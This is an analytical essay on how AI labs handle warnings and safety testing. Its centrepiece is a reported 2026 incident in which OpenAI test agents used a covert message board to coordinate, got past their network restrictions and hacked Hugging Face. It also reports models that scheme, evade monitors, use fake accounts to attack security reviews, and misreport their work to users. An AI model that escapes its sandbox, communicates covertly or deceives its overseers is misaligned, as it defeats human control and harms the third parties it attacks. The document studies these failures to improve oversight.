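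## The OpenAI test escape of 2026 and the reporting of unexpected model behavior

A survey of openness can show whether engineers feel able to report a problem, but not what happens to the report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of similar behavior in May, so the incident shows how an AI lab handled earlier near misses.

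Most of what is known about those staff decisions comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect their full ability. They were not supposed to have internet access. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

### The warnings before the intrusion

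Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate runs left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not explained what the team did next, and WIRED reports that the discovery apparently never reached the appropriate safety and security leaders.

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

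Late on July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. Responders investigated the next day and found signs of unauthorized administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, by July 6, had closed the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", according to WIRED. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

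| Date | What OpenAI staff found | What they did | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents on a message board and on the internet | Apparently did not tell the responsible leaders | 46 |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity from the hacking test | Let the run continue | 14 |
| July 5 | Unauthorized administrator access to an internal service | Shut the service down and rebuilt it | 6 |
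| July 7 | No new finding | Resumed the tests | 4 |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without naming a culprit, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that investigators connected the two events on July 20, a week after the intrusion had ended.

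OpenAI therefore had about 46 days between the first observation and the intrusion, and it took about 54 days to detect the activity that led it to discover the intrusion. The agents that the team saw in May were not attacking Hugging Face's production systems, so the 46 days measure how long somebody at OpenAI knew that agents could get past their restrictions, not how long an attack was under way.

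An earlier response might still have changed the research model's training, as well as closing a security hole. OpenAI trained the model while agents had access to the message board, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unauthorized channels and probing their surroundings. If the May observation had reached the people running the training, they could have stopped rewarding this behavior.

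### Four measures of how a lab handles surprises

The dates suggest four measures that a lab could track for every model surprise, including those that harm nobody.

| Measure | Definition | OpenAI's result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Report rate | Staff reports of model surprises per million agent-hours | Unknown, because OpenAI has not published the number of reports |
| Time to escalation | Time from the first observation until someone with authority to stop the work learns of it | At least 41 days for the leaders responsible for incident response |
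| Share of reports answered | Share on which someone with that authority records a decision and a reason by a set deadline | Unknown overall, though staff did answer the June 27 alert |
| Share first found by outsiders | Share of known surprises that someone outside the lab detected first | Depends on what counts as the surprise |

The 41 days run from May 26 to July 6, when the leaders still did not know about the message board. An average can easily omit a delay like this, which has not ended. Suppose staff report ten surprises, and eight reach a decision-maker in two days while two never do. If the lab averages only the eight completed cases, it will publish a time to escalation of two days. It should instead publish the share that arrived within two days (80%) and list the age of every report still waiting.

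When measuring how quickly a report reaches decision-makers, the lab must also specify which fact has to reach them. On July 5, news of the unauthorized access reached leaders quickly, and a crude measure would have counted the report as delivered at that point. But the leaders thought the problem was a compromised service and missed that agents were cooperating. One way to check what a decision-maker has understood is to ask them to write a two-sentence summary of the problem and have the person who first saw the problem correct it.

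The share of reports answered can also make a lab's handling of reports look better than it is. On June 27 people investigated the alert, reached a decision and gave advice, so the alert would count as answered. To check the quality of such answers, a lab could have a second reviewer, who doesn't know what happened afterwards, reconsider a random sample of the decisions to take no action.

The share of unexpected behaviors first found by outsiders depends on how the lab describes each event. Outsiders were the first to find that agents had broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI staff were the first to find, in May, that agents had reached the internet without permission. A lab could choose whichever description makes it look better, so it should record both the earliest related observation and the discovery of the harm.

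Outsiders can also find only what reaches them. They would never have seen agents leaving each other notes on an internal service, and a less watchful company than Hugging Face might have missed the intrusion. A low share of incidents found by outsiders is therefore weak evidence of good monitoring, but a high share is worrying because the lab is learning about its own models from the people they affect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

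None of the four measures would directly show that OpenAI had received separate but related warnings. The message board came up in May and again in June, but leaders did not know about it in July. A lab could keep one searchable log of unexpected model behavior and track how often investigators connect a new report to an earlier one. An engineer who searched such a log for "message board" on June 27 would have found the May observation if the team had entered it.

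### Why a report count is ambiguous

The report rate is the easiest of these measures to collect but the hardest to interpret. Edmondson ran into this problem in a 1996 study of hospital drug errors, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors (a correlation of 0.74), though Edmondson had expected better-led units to make fewer errors.

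The study covered eight units in two hospitals. Investigators spent six months looking for drug errors by reviewing patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days across the units. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error figures nor the survey answers, observed each unit and ranked it by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception.

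Edmondson concluded that staff in the open units were more willing to report. One piece of evidence is that errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while errors that investigators also found in the charts correlated at only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. This is the pattern to expect if good managers encourage reporting. But with eight units, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance, and Edmondson acknowledged that the study could not separate errors made from errors detected. The study is stronger evidence for distrusting a raw count than for reading a high count as a sign of openness.

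Aviation has collected voluntary reports for much longer. The US system began in 1976, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) marks its anniversary. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a United Airlines crew's near miss in October 1974, which was much like OpenAI's early warnings. It foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United shared the lesson only within the company.

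Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others now send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. Their regulator, the FAA, waives penalties for reporters who broke a rule unintentionally. The waiver applies only if the reporter files within ten days and has no violation in the previous five years, and it excludes crimes and accidents. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA removes names and destroys the originals. When a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

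Yearly totals are hard to interpret even in this well-run system. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA took the growth since 2020 as a good sign. But the pandemic had grounded many flights in 2020, and the 2023 total was slightly below that of 2019, so much of the growth probably reflects the return of air traffic. The public database doesn't provide a reliable count either, since fewer than 20% of reports enter it, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

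Asking people directly does not solve the problem either. NASA also ran a survey in which pilots recalled how often they had met various safety events. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reports a review's conclusion that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends. For one type of event, landing while another aircraft was on the same runway, 240 pilots recalled 928 cases, and National Academies reviewers found that 20 pilots accounted for 54% of the total. One pilot claimed 100. If an AI lab asks its researchers how many surprises they saw last year, a few people who give large, round numbers may largely determine the total.

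The aviation system is still worth copying, mainly as a way to find hazards. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. An AI lab could adopt the five-day screening deadline and the protection for honest mistakes, which would help an engineer admit to giving an agent too much access. It would struggle to copy the separation between NASA and the FAA, because the person who reads a report in a lab usually works for the same executives as the person who wrote it. On a team of eight, removing a name also does little to hide who wrote the report. Protecting honest mistakes would not remove other reasons for staying silent, such as pressure to ship or the fear of stopping a colleague's experiment over nothing.

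### When reports double

The number of reports depends on how many surprises happen, how many of them staff notice and how many of those they report:

reports = surprises × share noticed × share of noticed surprises reported

Suppose a lab received 20 reports last year and its agents work the same number of hours this year. The table shows three things that could have happened since.

| | Last year | Staff report more | Models misbehave more | Models misbehave more and staff report less |
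|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprises | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of noticed surprises reported | 40% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

In the second column, the lab has replaced a long incident form with a one-line message and started telling people what came of their reports. In the third, it has begun using a more persistent model, which tries forbidden routes when the permitted ones fail. Reports double in both cases. The last column is the most dangerous because surprises have doubled while the number of reports has stayed at 20, and an executive could mistake that unchanged number for stability.

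To tell these cases apart, the lab needs a second way of finding surprises that does not rely on staff. Hospital investigators used patients' charts, and an AI lab can search its logs. It needs software that searches every session, because a small random sample would contain too few surprises. If the lab reviews 1% of sessions, it should expect to find one surprise when there are 100 and two when there are 200, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

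The search will miss some surprises too, but the lab can estimate how many by comparing its results with the staff reports. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose staff report 40 surprises and the search finds 60, including 24 (60%) of those 40. If the search catches the same share of all surprises, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100, so reporting has improved. If the search instead finds 120, still including 24 of the 40, the total is 120 ÷ 0.6, or 200, so the models are misbehaving more.

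The estimate assumes that the search is no more likely to find surprises that staff noticed than ones they missed. In practice, staff and the search will both tend to catch the obvious surprises, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Comparing the two years is still useful if this bias stays roughly constant, which requires running the same search on both years' logs.

OpenAI's investigation shows that a search on this scale is possible. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning and actions in millions of past runs and found that forms of cheating had increased during the training that led to the research model. But by then OpenAI knew what to look for, and a search can only count kinds of behavior that somebody has already described. Engineers can report behavior that puzzles them before anyone has described it, which is a good reason to keep asking for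 staff reports even when the software finds more.

### What METR's 44 incidents count

Some people have tried to count cases of unexpected model behavior across companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026 after an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR collected 44 incidents in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where these incidents came from.

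| Origin | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that the companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on three of its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies' private disclosures, shared anonymously | 2 |

METR did not convert the total into a rate by dividing it by a measure of how much the agents worked. Such a rate would not have been meaningful, because the 18 incidents from METR's own tests are only those that reviewers found most interesting in a quick look at more than 100 successful cheats. If METR had listed every cheat, the total would have passed 120 even though the models behaved the same way.

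Which incidents are public depends on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic accounts for seven times as many as OpenAI, and Google and Meta account for none. Ranking the companies by these figures would penalize Anthropic for its detailed reports, much as a hospital would penalize reporting if it disciplined the units that reported the most drug errors. METR used an AI agent to search public documents and kept only the incidents described in enough detail, so a company could also stay off the list by writing vaguely. METR cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

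Only two of the 44 came from companies' private disclosures, even though the companies were taking part in a study of this risk. The study's terms made it easy to withhold information. Any company could leave without METR disclosing it, and could redact or anonymize its own non-public information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

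Public databases have a similar weakness, because their counts depend partly on how editors search. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, partly because an editor had been searching news from Southeastern Europe for older cases missing from the database. Such collections are useful for learning what can go wrong. In METR's 44 incidents, for example, no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. But METR could include only incidents it knew about, and those in which an agent hid the evidence would be the least likely to be included.

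### How far hindsight explains the decisions

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but says it is judging in hindsight. This defense is stronger for some of the decisions than for others.

It is fairly strong for June 27. The agents were taking a hacking test, so suspicious network activity may have looked like the test working as planned, and nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents alone had produced nearly seven moderate alerts a day. If the on-call staff regularly saw alerts like the one on June 27, and almost all turned out to be harmless, letting the run continue may have been a reasonable decision under a bad rule. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge this without seeing the other alerts. It would help to have reviewers score the June 27 file alongside harmless cases without knowing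 which is which.

The defense is weaker for May, when the agents reached the internet even though OpenAI had forbidden it. It was possible to recognize that a barrier had failed without knowing what would get through it seven weeks later.

A lab can make future claims of hindsight easier to check by having whoever lets a run continue write down why the behavior seems harmless and what new finding would change the decision. If the note from June 27 had included the condition "stop if the agents gain more access", the discovery of July 5 would have met it, and the question on July 7 would have been whether anyone had a good reason to resume. Such notes also protect staff by showing what a careful person could have known at the time.

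### A default to pause

OpenAI has since announced that automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of agents in more of its research. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and is defining which behaviors require escalation and who can order a stop.

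The default to pause is the most important change because it reverses the burden of proof. On June 27 the alert was real and responders knew where it came from, but they saw no need to stop. Under the new rule, if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, they would have had to pause unless they could show it was a false alarm.

The events of July 19 give a rough test of the rule. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. A pause by 12:33, 30 minutes after the alert, would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But responders only later traced the alert to the hacking test, so at 12:33 they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt tests by type, and a lab that copies its rule will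 need similar tools.

Both 30-minute limits are easy to turn into behavioral indicators, such as the share of severe alerts that reached a person in time and the share of unresolved ones that led to a pause. The first limit is measured from when a person or system flags the activity, so it leaves out any delay before that. Agents first wrote an unauthorized file to the shared service on April 20, about 36 days before the team's observation in May. A lab should estimate this earlier delay by searching old logs after each incident.

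The second indicator applies only to the most severe alerts, so staff could meet it by labeling fewer alerts severe. The lab should track how many alerts staff downgrade and have someone else recheck a sample of them. It should also count unnecessary pauses without trying to eliminate them. If every pause in a year was justified, staff are probably waiting until they are sure before pausing, which the rule was meant to prevent.

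A bigger gap is that OpenAI sets no time limit for escalating problems that employees notice. It promises appropriate escalation for these, while its 30-minute notification goal covers automated monitors. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but the first known warning came from a team of employees in May, about 46 days before it. A lab should also set a deadline for responding to human reports, perhaps one working day for a first decision, and publish how often it meets that deadline.

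### The limits on outside investigators

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The agreement covered June 26 to July 13 and seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the investigation.

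The dates covered by the independent investigation excluded the observation in May and the alert of July 19, and its questions didn't cover the staff decisions in between. Greenblatt, who took part for Redwood, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies among the subjects outside the agreement (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Critics complained that the scope was far too narrow, and that the report was not independent because OpenAI could redact it and the investigators depended on the company's goodwill for access.

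The complaint about scope is justified for anyone who wants to assess OpenAI's safety culture. The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth about the agents' behavior and how OpenAI had assembled the data, but they had no mandate to ask why the May observation did not reach the leaders. The public account of who knew what, and when, therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's report, which its own employees wrote.

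The complaint about independence needs more qualification. METR took no payment, although OpenAI supplied computing credits that METR values at about $400,000. METR says its report notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to its conclusions. When the investigators found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. However, the investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgment during drafting and redaction. A reader commenting on METR's earlier study of the four companies made the same point, writing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

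A legal duty could reduce that dependence, but the EU's reporting rules may not cover a model that was never on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these researchers would be able to run the models involved, examine training data and interview staff. METR wants the interviews mainly as a way to explain why the models misbehaved. To judge culture, investigators should also ask the on-call staff what they knew on June 27, whom they thought they could call, and what consequences they would have faced for stopping the run.

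## Model launches from 2024 to 2026 and the rigor of safety testing under deadlines

A launch is harder to postpone than an internal test, because customers, investors and rivals may already know the date. Since 2024, employees and outside testers have complained that AI labs let launch dates limit safety testing. The companies have usually replied that they tested enough, and outsiders have rarely had the records to determine who was right.

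### From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, in May 2024. Staff later told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A company representative acknowledged that OpenAI had compressed its safety review into one week and said the company was rethinking the process. A spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety.

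The launch party is the best-known detail, but it is weak evidence because a company can book a party early and still cancel it. The one-week review is stronger evidence because OpenAI conceded it. But the team could have finished every planned test that week by working nights, or it could have dropped half of them, and the public accounts don't show which happened.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's new models had days for work that had once taken months. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR also said it had limited time to test two of those models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI denied compromising on safety and credited automation for the shorter schedule. In a blog post that month, OpenAI said that its automated tests could keep up with more frequent model updates, and that experts still checked in depth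 that the tests measured the right things.

Google drew a different complaint because it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish its first safety report on the model until April 16. Google replied that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. That may be true, but people used the model for three weeks before they could read the test results.

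Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, launched in May 2025, shows why it matters which version of a model people test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in its safety report, which counts in its favor, and said it had since fixed a fault in that version. However, Apollo's warning applied to a version that Anthropic never launched, so readers had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own tests to judge whether the fix had worked.

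OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after saying on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the level at which its policy demands the strongest safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope.

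Less than four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute published a less favorable result. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can improve on one set of tests and get worse on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's evaluations, so the institute had also tested Astra before launch. An auditor should ask how much of the later result was already known on September 3.

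In August 2026, WIRED published further staff accounts of pressure to ship. Such accounts are useful leads, but people who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues, and employees can feel great pressure even when their team completes every test. An assessor has to compare the testing a lab planned with the testing it did to find out whether the pressure changed it.

### How a date shaped NASA's judgments

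The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The board that investigated the accident also studied the program's schedule. NASA had committed to launching a connecting section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down the days.

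Foam had struck another shuttle's booster rocket in October 2002. Managers asked engineers to find the cause, but set a deadline that fell after the next launch and later moved it past Columbia's. The next shuttle and Columbia both flew before anyone had explained the problem. The investigators concluded that the pressure to meet the 2004 date may have begun to influence such decisions.

Engineers asked for images of the damaged wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when they should have been able to expect proof that it was safe. Managers also worried that treating the foam as a serious hazard would delay later flights.

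At NASA, the deadline affected small decisions, such as when an investigation was due and how much evidence would justify a delay, though nobody is known to have decided that the deadline mattered more than the crew. A safety culture survey could easily miss this, because each manager could honestly say that safety came first. The dates on documents are better evidence. At an AI lab, they could show that the investigation of an unexplained test result was due a week after launch.

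AI labs mostly choose their own launch dates and can move them, whereas delaying a shuttle launch could force NASA to reschedule space station construction. But labs launch models far more often than NASA launched shuttles, so a team that relaxes its testing standard slightly with each launch could do so several times a year.

### Seven indicators

Outsiders or auditors could use the following indicators to compare launches. Most require internal records, so outsiders can rely on them only if a lab publishes the records or shows them to an auditor.

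| Indicator | Definition | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the final version | Days from the last change to the model or its safeguards until release | Auditor |
| Coverage | Share of planned tests that staff ran on the final version before approving release | Auditor |
| Outside access | Days that outside testers had the final version before release | Auditor or the testers |
| Late changes to thresholds | Times the lab loosened a pass mark or a required safeguard in the 30 days before release | Auditor, or anyone if the lab publishes its policy |
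| Deviations logged | Departures from the test plan that staff recorded before release, as a share of all those an auditor finds | Auditor |
| Delay of the safety report | Days from first public use until publication | Anyone |
| Launches delayed or stopped | Share of launches with a missed pass mark that the lab delayed or stopped | Auditor |

Auditors need a strict definition of the final version, because labs often keep training a model while others test it. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI ran some of its tests on earlier versions, which the company called basically identical to the ones it launched. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI labs on safety, OpenAI said outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. An auditor should count the days for each separately, so that three weeks with an early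 version and one day with the final one are not recorded as 22 days of outside access.

The release date also needs a definition. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, and paying subscribers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The date should be that of first public use, even if the company calls the release experimental. Otherwise, a company could easily make a late safety report look punctual. A lab should also calculate the first five indicators for the day its own staff begin using a model, since internal use carries risks too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before public release.

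Companies can have good reasons for changing thresholds late. Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the model so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may be more realistic, since few companies can stop a determined employee with the right access. But an auditor should ask whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard and who approved the change. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it confirms the risk has changed and announces the adjustment. These conditions help because they give outsiders something to check.

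A 30-day limit would miss slower changes, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to roll back its commitment to pause, which Axios also reports. So a lab should publish every version of its policy with its date. It should separately count changes that tighten a standard, or it might hesitate to add a test when staff discover a new danger late.

The number of days of outside access is also a weak indicator of what testers could do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. If outsiders are permanently present, it is more useful to ask whether they could test the final version and whether anyone changed the launch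 plan because of what they found.

METR designed its review of four AI companies to recur periodically, independently of any launch. This schedule puts assessors under less pressure to finish before a launch and lets them examine models that a company never releases. But they may arrive months after a rushed launch, when staff no longer remember why a test was dropped, so companies still need to keep records for each model.

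### Two invented launches

Suppose two labs each plan 40 safety tests before launching a model. The first announces that it tested its model for more than six weeks. The second tests its model for less than two weeks, and a newspaper calls the launch rushed.

| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Total testing time | 45 days | 12 days |
| Time with the final version | 3 days | 9 days |
| Coverage | 12 of 40 tests (30%) | 38 of 40 tests (95%) |
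| Outside access to the final version | None, after 21 days with an earlier one | 7 days |
| Thresholds loosened in the last 30 days | 1 | 0 |
| Deviations logged | 0 of 29 | 2 of 2 |
| Safety report | 20 days after release | Day of release |
| Launch date | Kept | Moved back 4 days |

The second lab has much better evidence about the model it released. The first lab spent most of its 45 days on versions that it later changed, and outside testers never saw the final version. The lab also skipped 28 tests on that version, loosened a pass mark, and recorded none of these 29 deviations. An executive who counted only logged deviations would think the first lab had followed its plan more faithfully than the second.

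The first lab might be justified in skipping the 28 tests. Its earlier results probably still apply if the last change only made the model's tone less formal, but they may not if the change was another round of training to make the model more persistent. An auditor could check by running five of the skipped tests, chosen at random, on the final version. If even one result differed substantially, the lab would have a poor case for relying on its earlier results for the other 23.

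The second lab's figures could also mislead. The two tests it skipped may have been the ones for biological weapons, which matter more than many of the other 38 combined. The lab may also have written an easy plan. A lab that ran half its planned tests can raise its coverage from 50% to 100% by deleting the rest from the plan, so an auditor should keep a dated copy of the plan from before testing began and ask an outside expert whether that version covers the main hazards.

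An outsider would normally learn only three of the facts in the table: the date of the safety report, the outside access if testers disclosed it, and the delay if the original date was public. A company can also easily announce the total testing time, but unfortunately the weaker launch looks better on that figure.

### Why the length of testing misleads

Automation makes total testing time even less informative. Suppose a lab has 20,000 test tasks that take a model 15 minutes each. One copy of the model would need 5,000 hours, or about 208 days. Running 500 copies at once would cut that to ten hours without making the test any less thorough.

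People take longer to understand the results. If software flags 2% of the tasks for review, staff have 400 records to read. At 20 minutes per record, five people who each read for six hours a day would need about four and a half days. If the lab launches two days after the test, they will have read only 180 of the 400. The share of flagged records that someone read before approval would therefore be a better indicator than the number of days or tasks.

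Some discoveries also take time, even with more computers. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. Testers need time to think of a new attack, see it fail and try a variation. Engineers then need time to repair any flaws and test the repairs. One person's recollection about one model cannot establish how long testing should take, but it suggests recording when testers found their last serious problem. If they were still finding one every two days when the lab approved the launch, testing probably ended too early.

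A large automated test can still miss rare failures. If none of the 20,000 tasks ended in a severe failure, the true rate could still be up to about 1 in 6,700, by the rule of three. At ten million customer tasks a day, that would mean up to about 1,500 severe failures daily. Even this estimate assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks drawn from its own staff's coding work, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. This is good evidence about coding work inside OpenAI but much weaker evidence about how an agent behaves in an unfamiliar setting. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Fewer flags, like fewer staff reports,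 therefore don't necessarily mean less misbehavior. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra's improvement was at least partly real, but a lab that reports fewer flags should also report how many planted examples of misbehavior its monitors caught.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the evidence from one cancelled launch

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done for users, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes reaching for outside tools even when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

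The decision is evidence in OpenAI's favor. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks, and the company gave it up a day before its annual developer conference. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson. A decision that hurts the company is more convincing than a statement that safety comes first.

But the decision came when another accident would have been unusually damaging for OpenAI. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) recounts that the company's agents had already breached an Australian health statistics site and several US government websites. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. A company that cared only about its reputation might also have cancelled the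 launch, so stopping a similar model after a year without such incidents would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

A count of cancelled launches also leaves out the launches that should have been cancelled. Suppose two labs each plan ten launches and cancel one. At the first lab, four models fail a safety test, and the lab launches three of them anyway. At the second, only the cancelled model fails. A third lab that cancels nothing might have had no failures, or it might have set its pass marks so low that no model could fail.

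OpenAI's and Anthropic's different decisions in August 2026 are therefore hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models, while Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. OpenAI may have been more cautious, or Anthropic may have had less to fix. Anthropic had also restricted its Claude Mythos model to approved organizations, a precaution that a count of delays would miss.

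A launch can be delayed for more than one reason. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then took extra time for safety. Only the extra time reflects a decision about Astra itself. Before the pause, safety experts had told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion may already have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. An auditor who records delays should also record when a lab first had evidence that a threshold might have been crossed, and how long the lab took to act.

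OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). To judge the decision to shelve it, an auditor would need to know where the bar was before the tests and whether earlier models had cleared it. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and making it persistent enough to finish a job. That trade-off is real, but a team under pressure could use it to lower the bar slightly and describe the change as making the model less lazy. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra even though it had become harder to monitor. The company may have had good reasons to treat that decline as less serious than the declines in honesty and restraint, and it should have written them down before it saw the results.

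The auditor should also find out who made the decision. OpenAI has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. This puts the assessors closer to the engineers, who can then fix problems sooner. But regulators and staff can no longer identify one team responsible for saying a model is too dangerous, so each manager can assume that somebody else would have objected.

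OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and intends to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. An auditor could run the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed on GPT-6.2 Astra, using September's pass marks. If GPT-6.2 Astra passes, the delay gave OpenAI time to fix the problem. If it passes only under a lower mark, OpenAI postponed the risk by about two months.

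## The Hanford waste plant and the treatment of engineers who object

An engineer who thinks a launch or a test is a mistake usually has to tell the people who want it to go ahead, and their response affects whether the next engineer speaks up. A well-documented example comes from the Hanford site in Washington State, where the US Department of Energy hired Bechtel National to build a plant that turns radioactive waste into glass.

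Hanford holds 56 million gallons of radioactive waste. Bechtel began building the treatment plant in 2001, and 18 years later the Department of Energy still did not expect to treat the most radioactive waste until 2036, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). The Hanford Advisory Board (2012), which advises the department on the cleanup, called the plant the first of its kind and said the project's culture must support people who challenge the design to expose its weaknesses.

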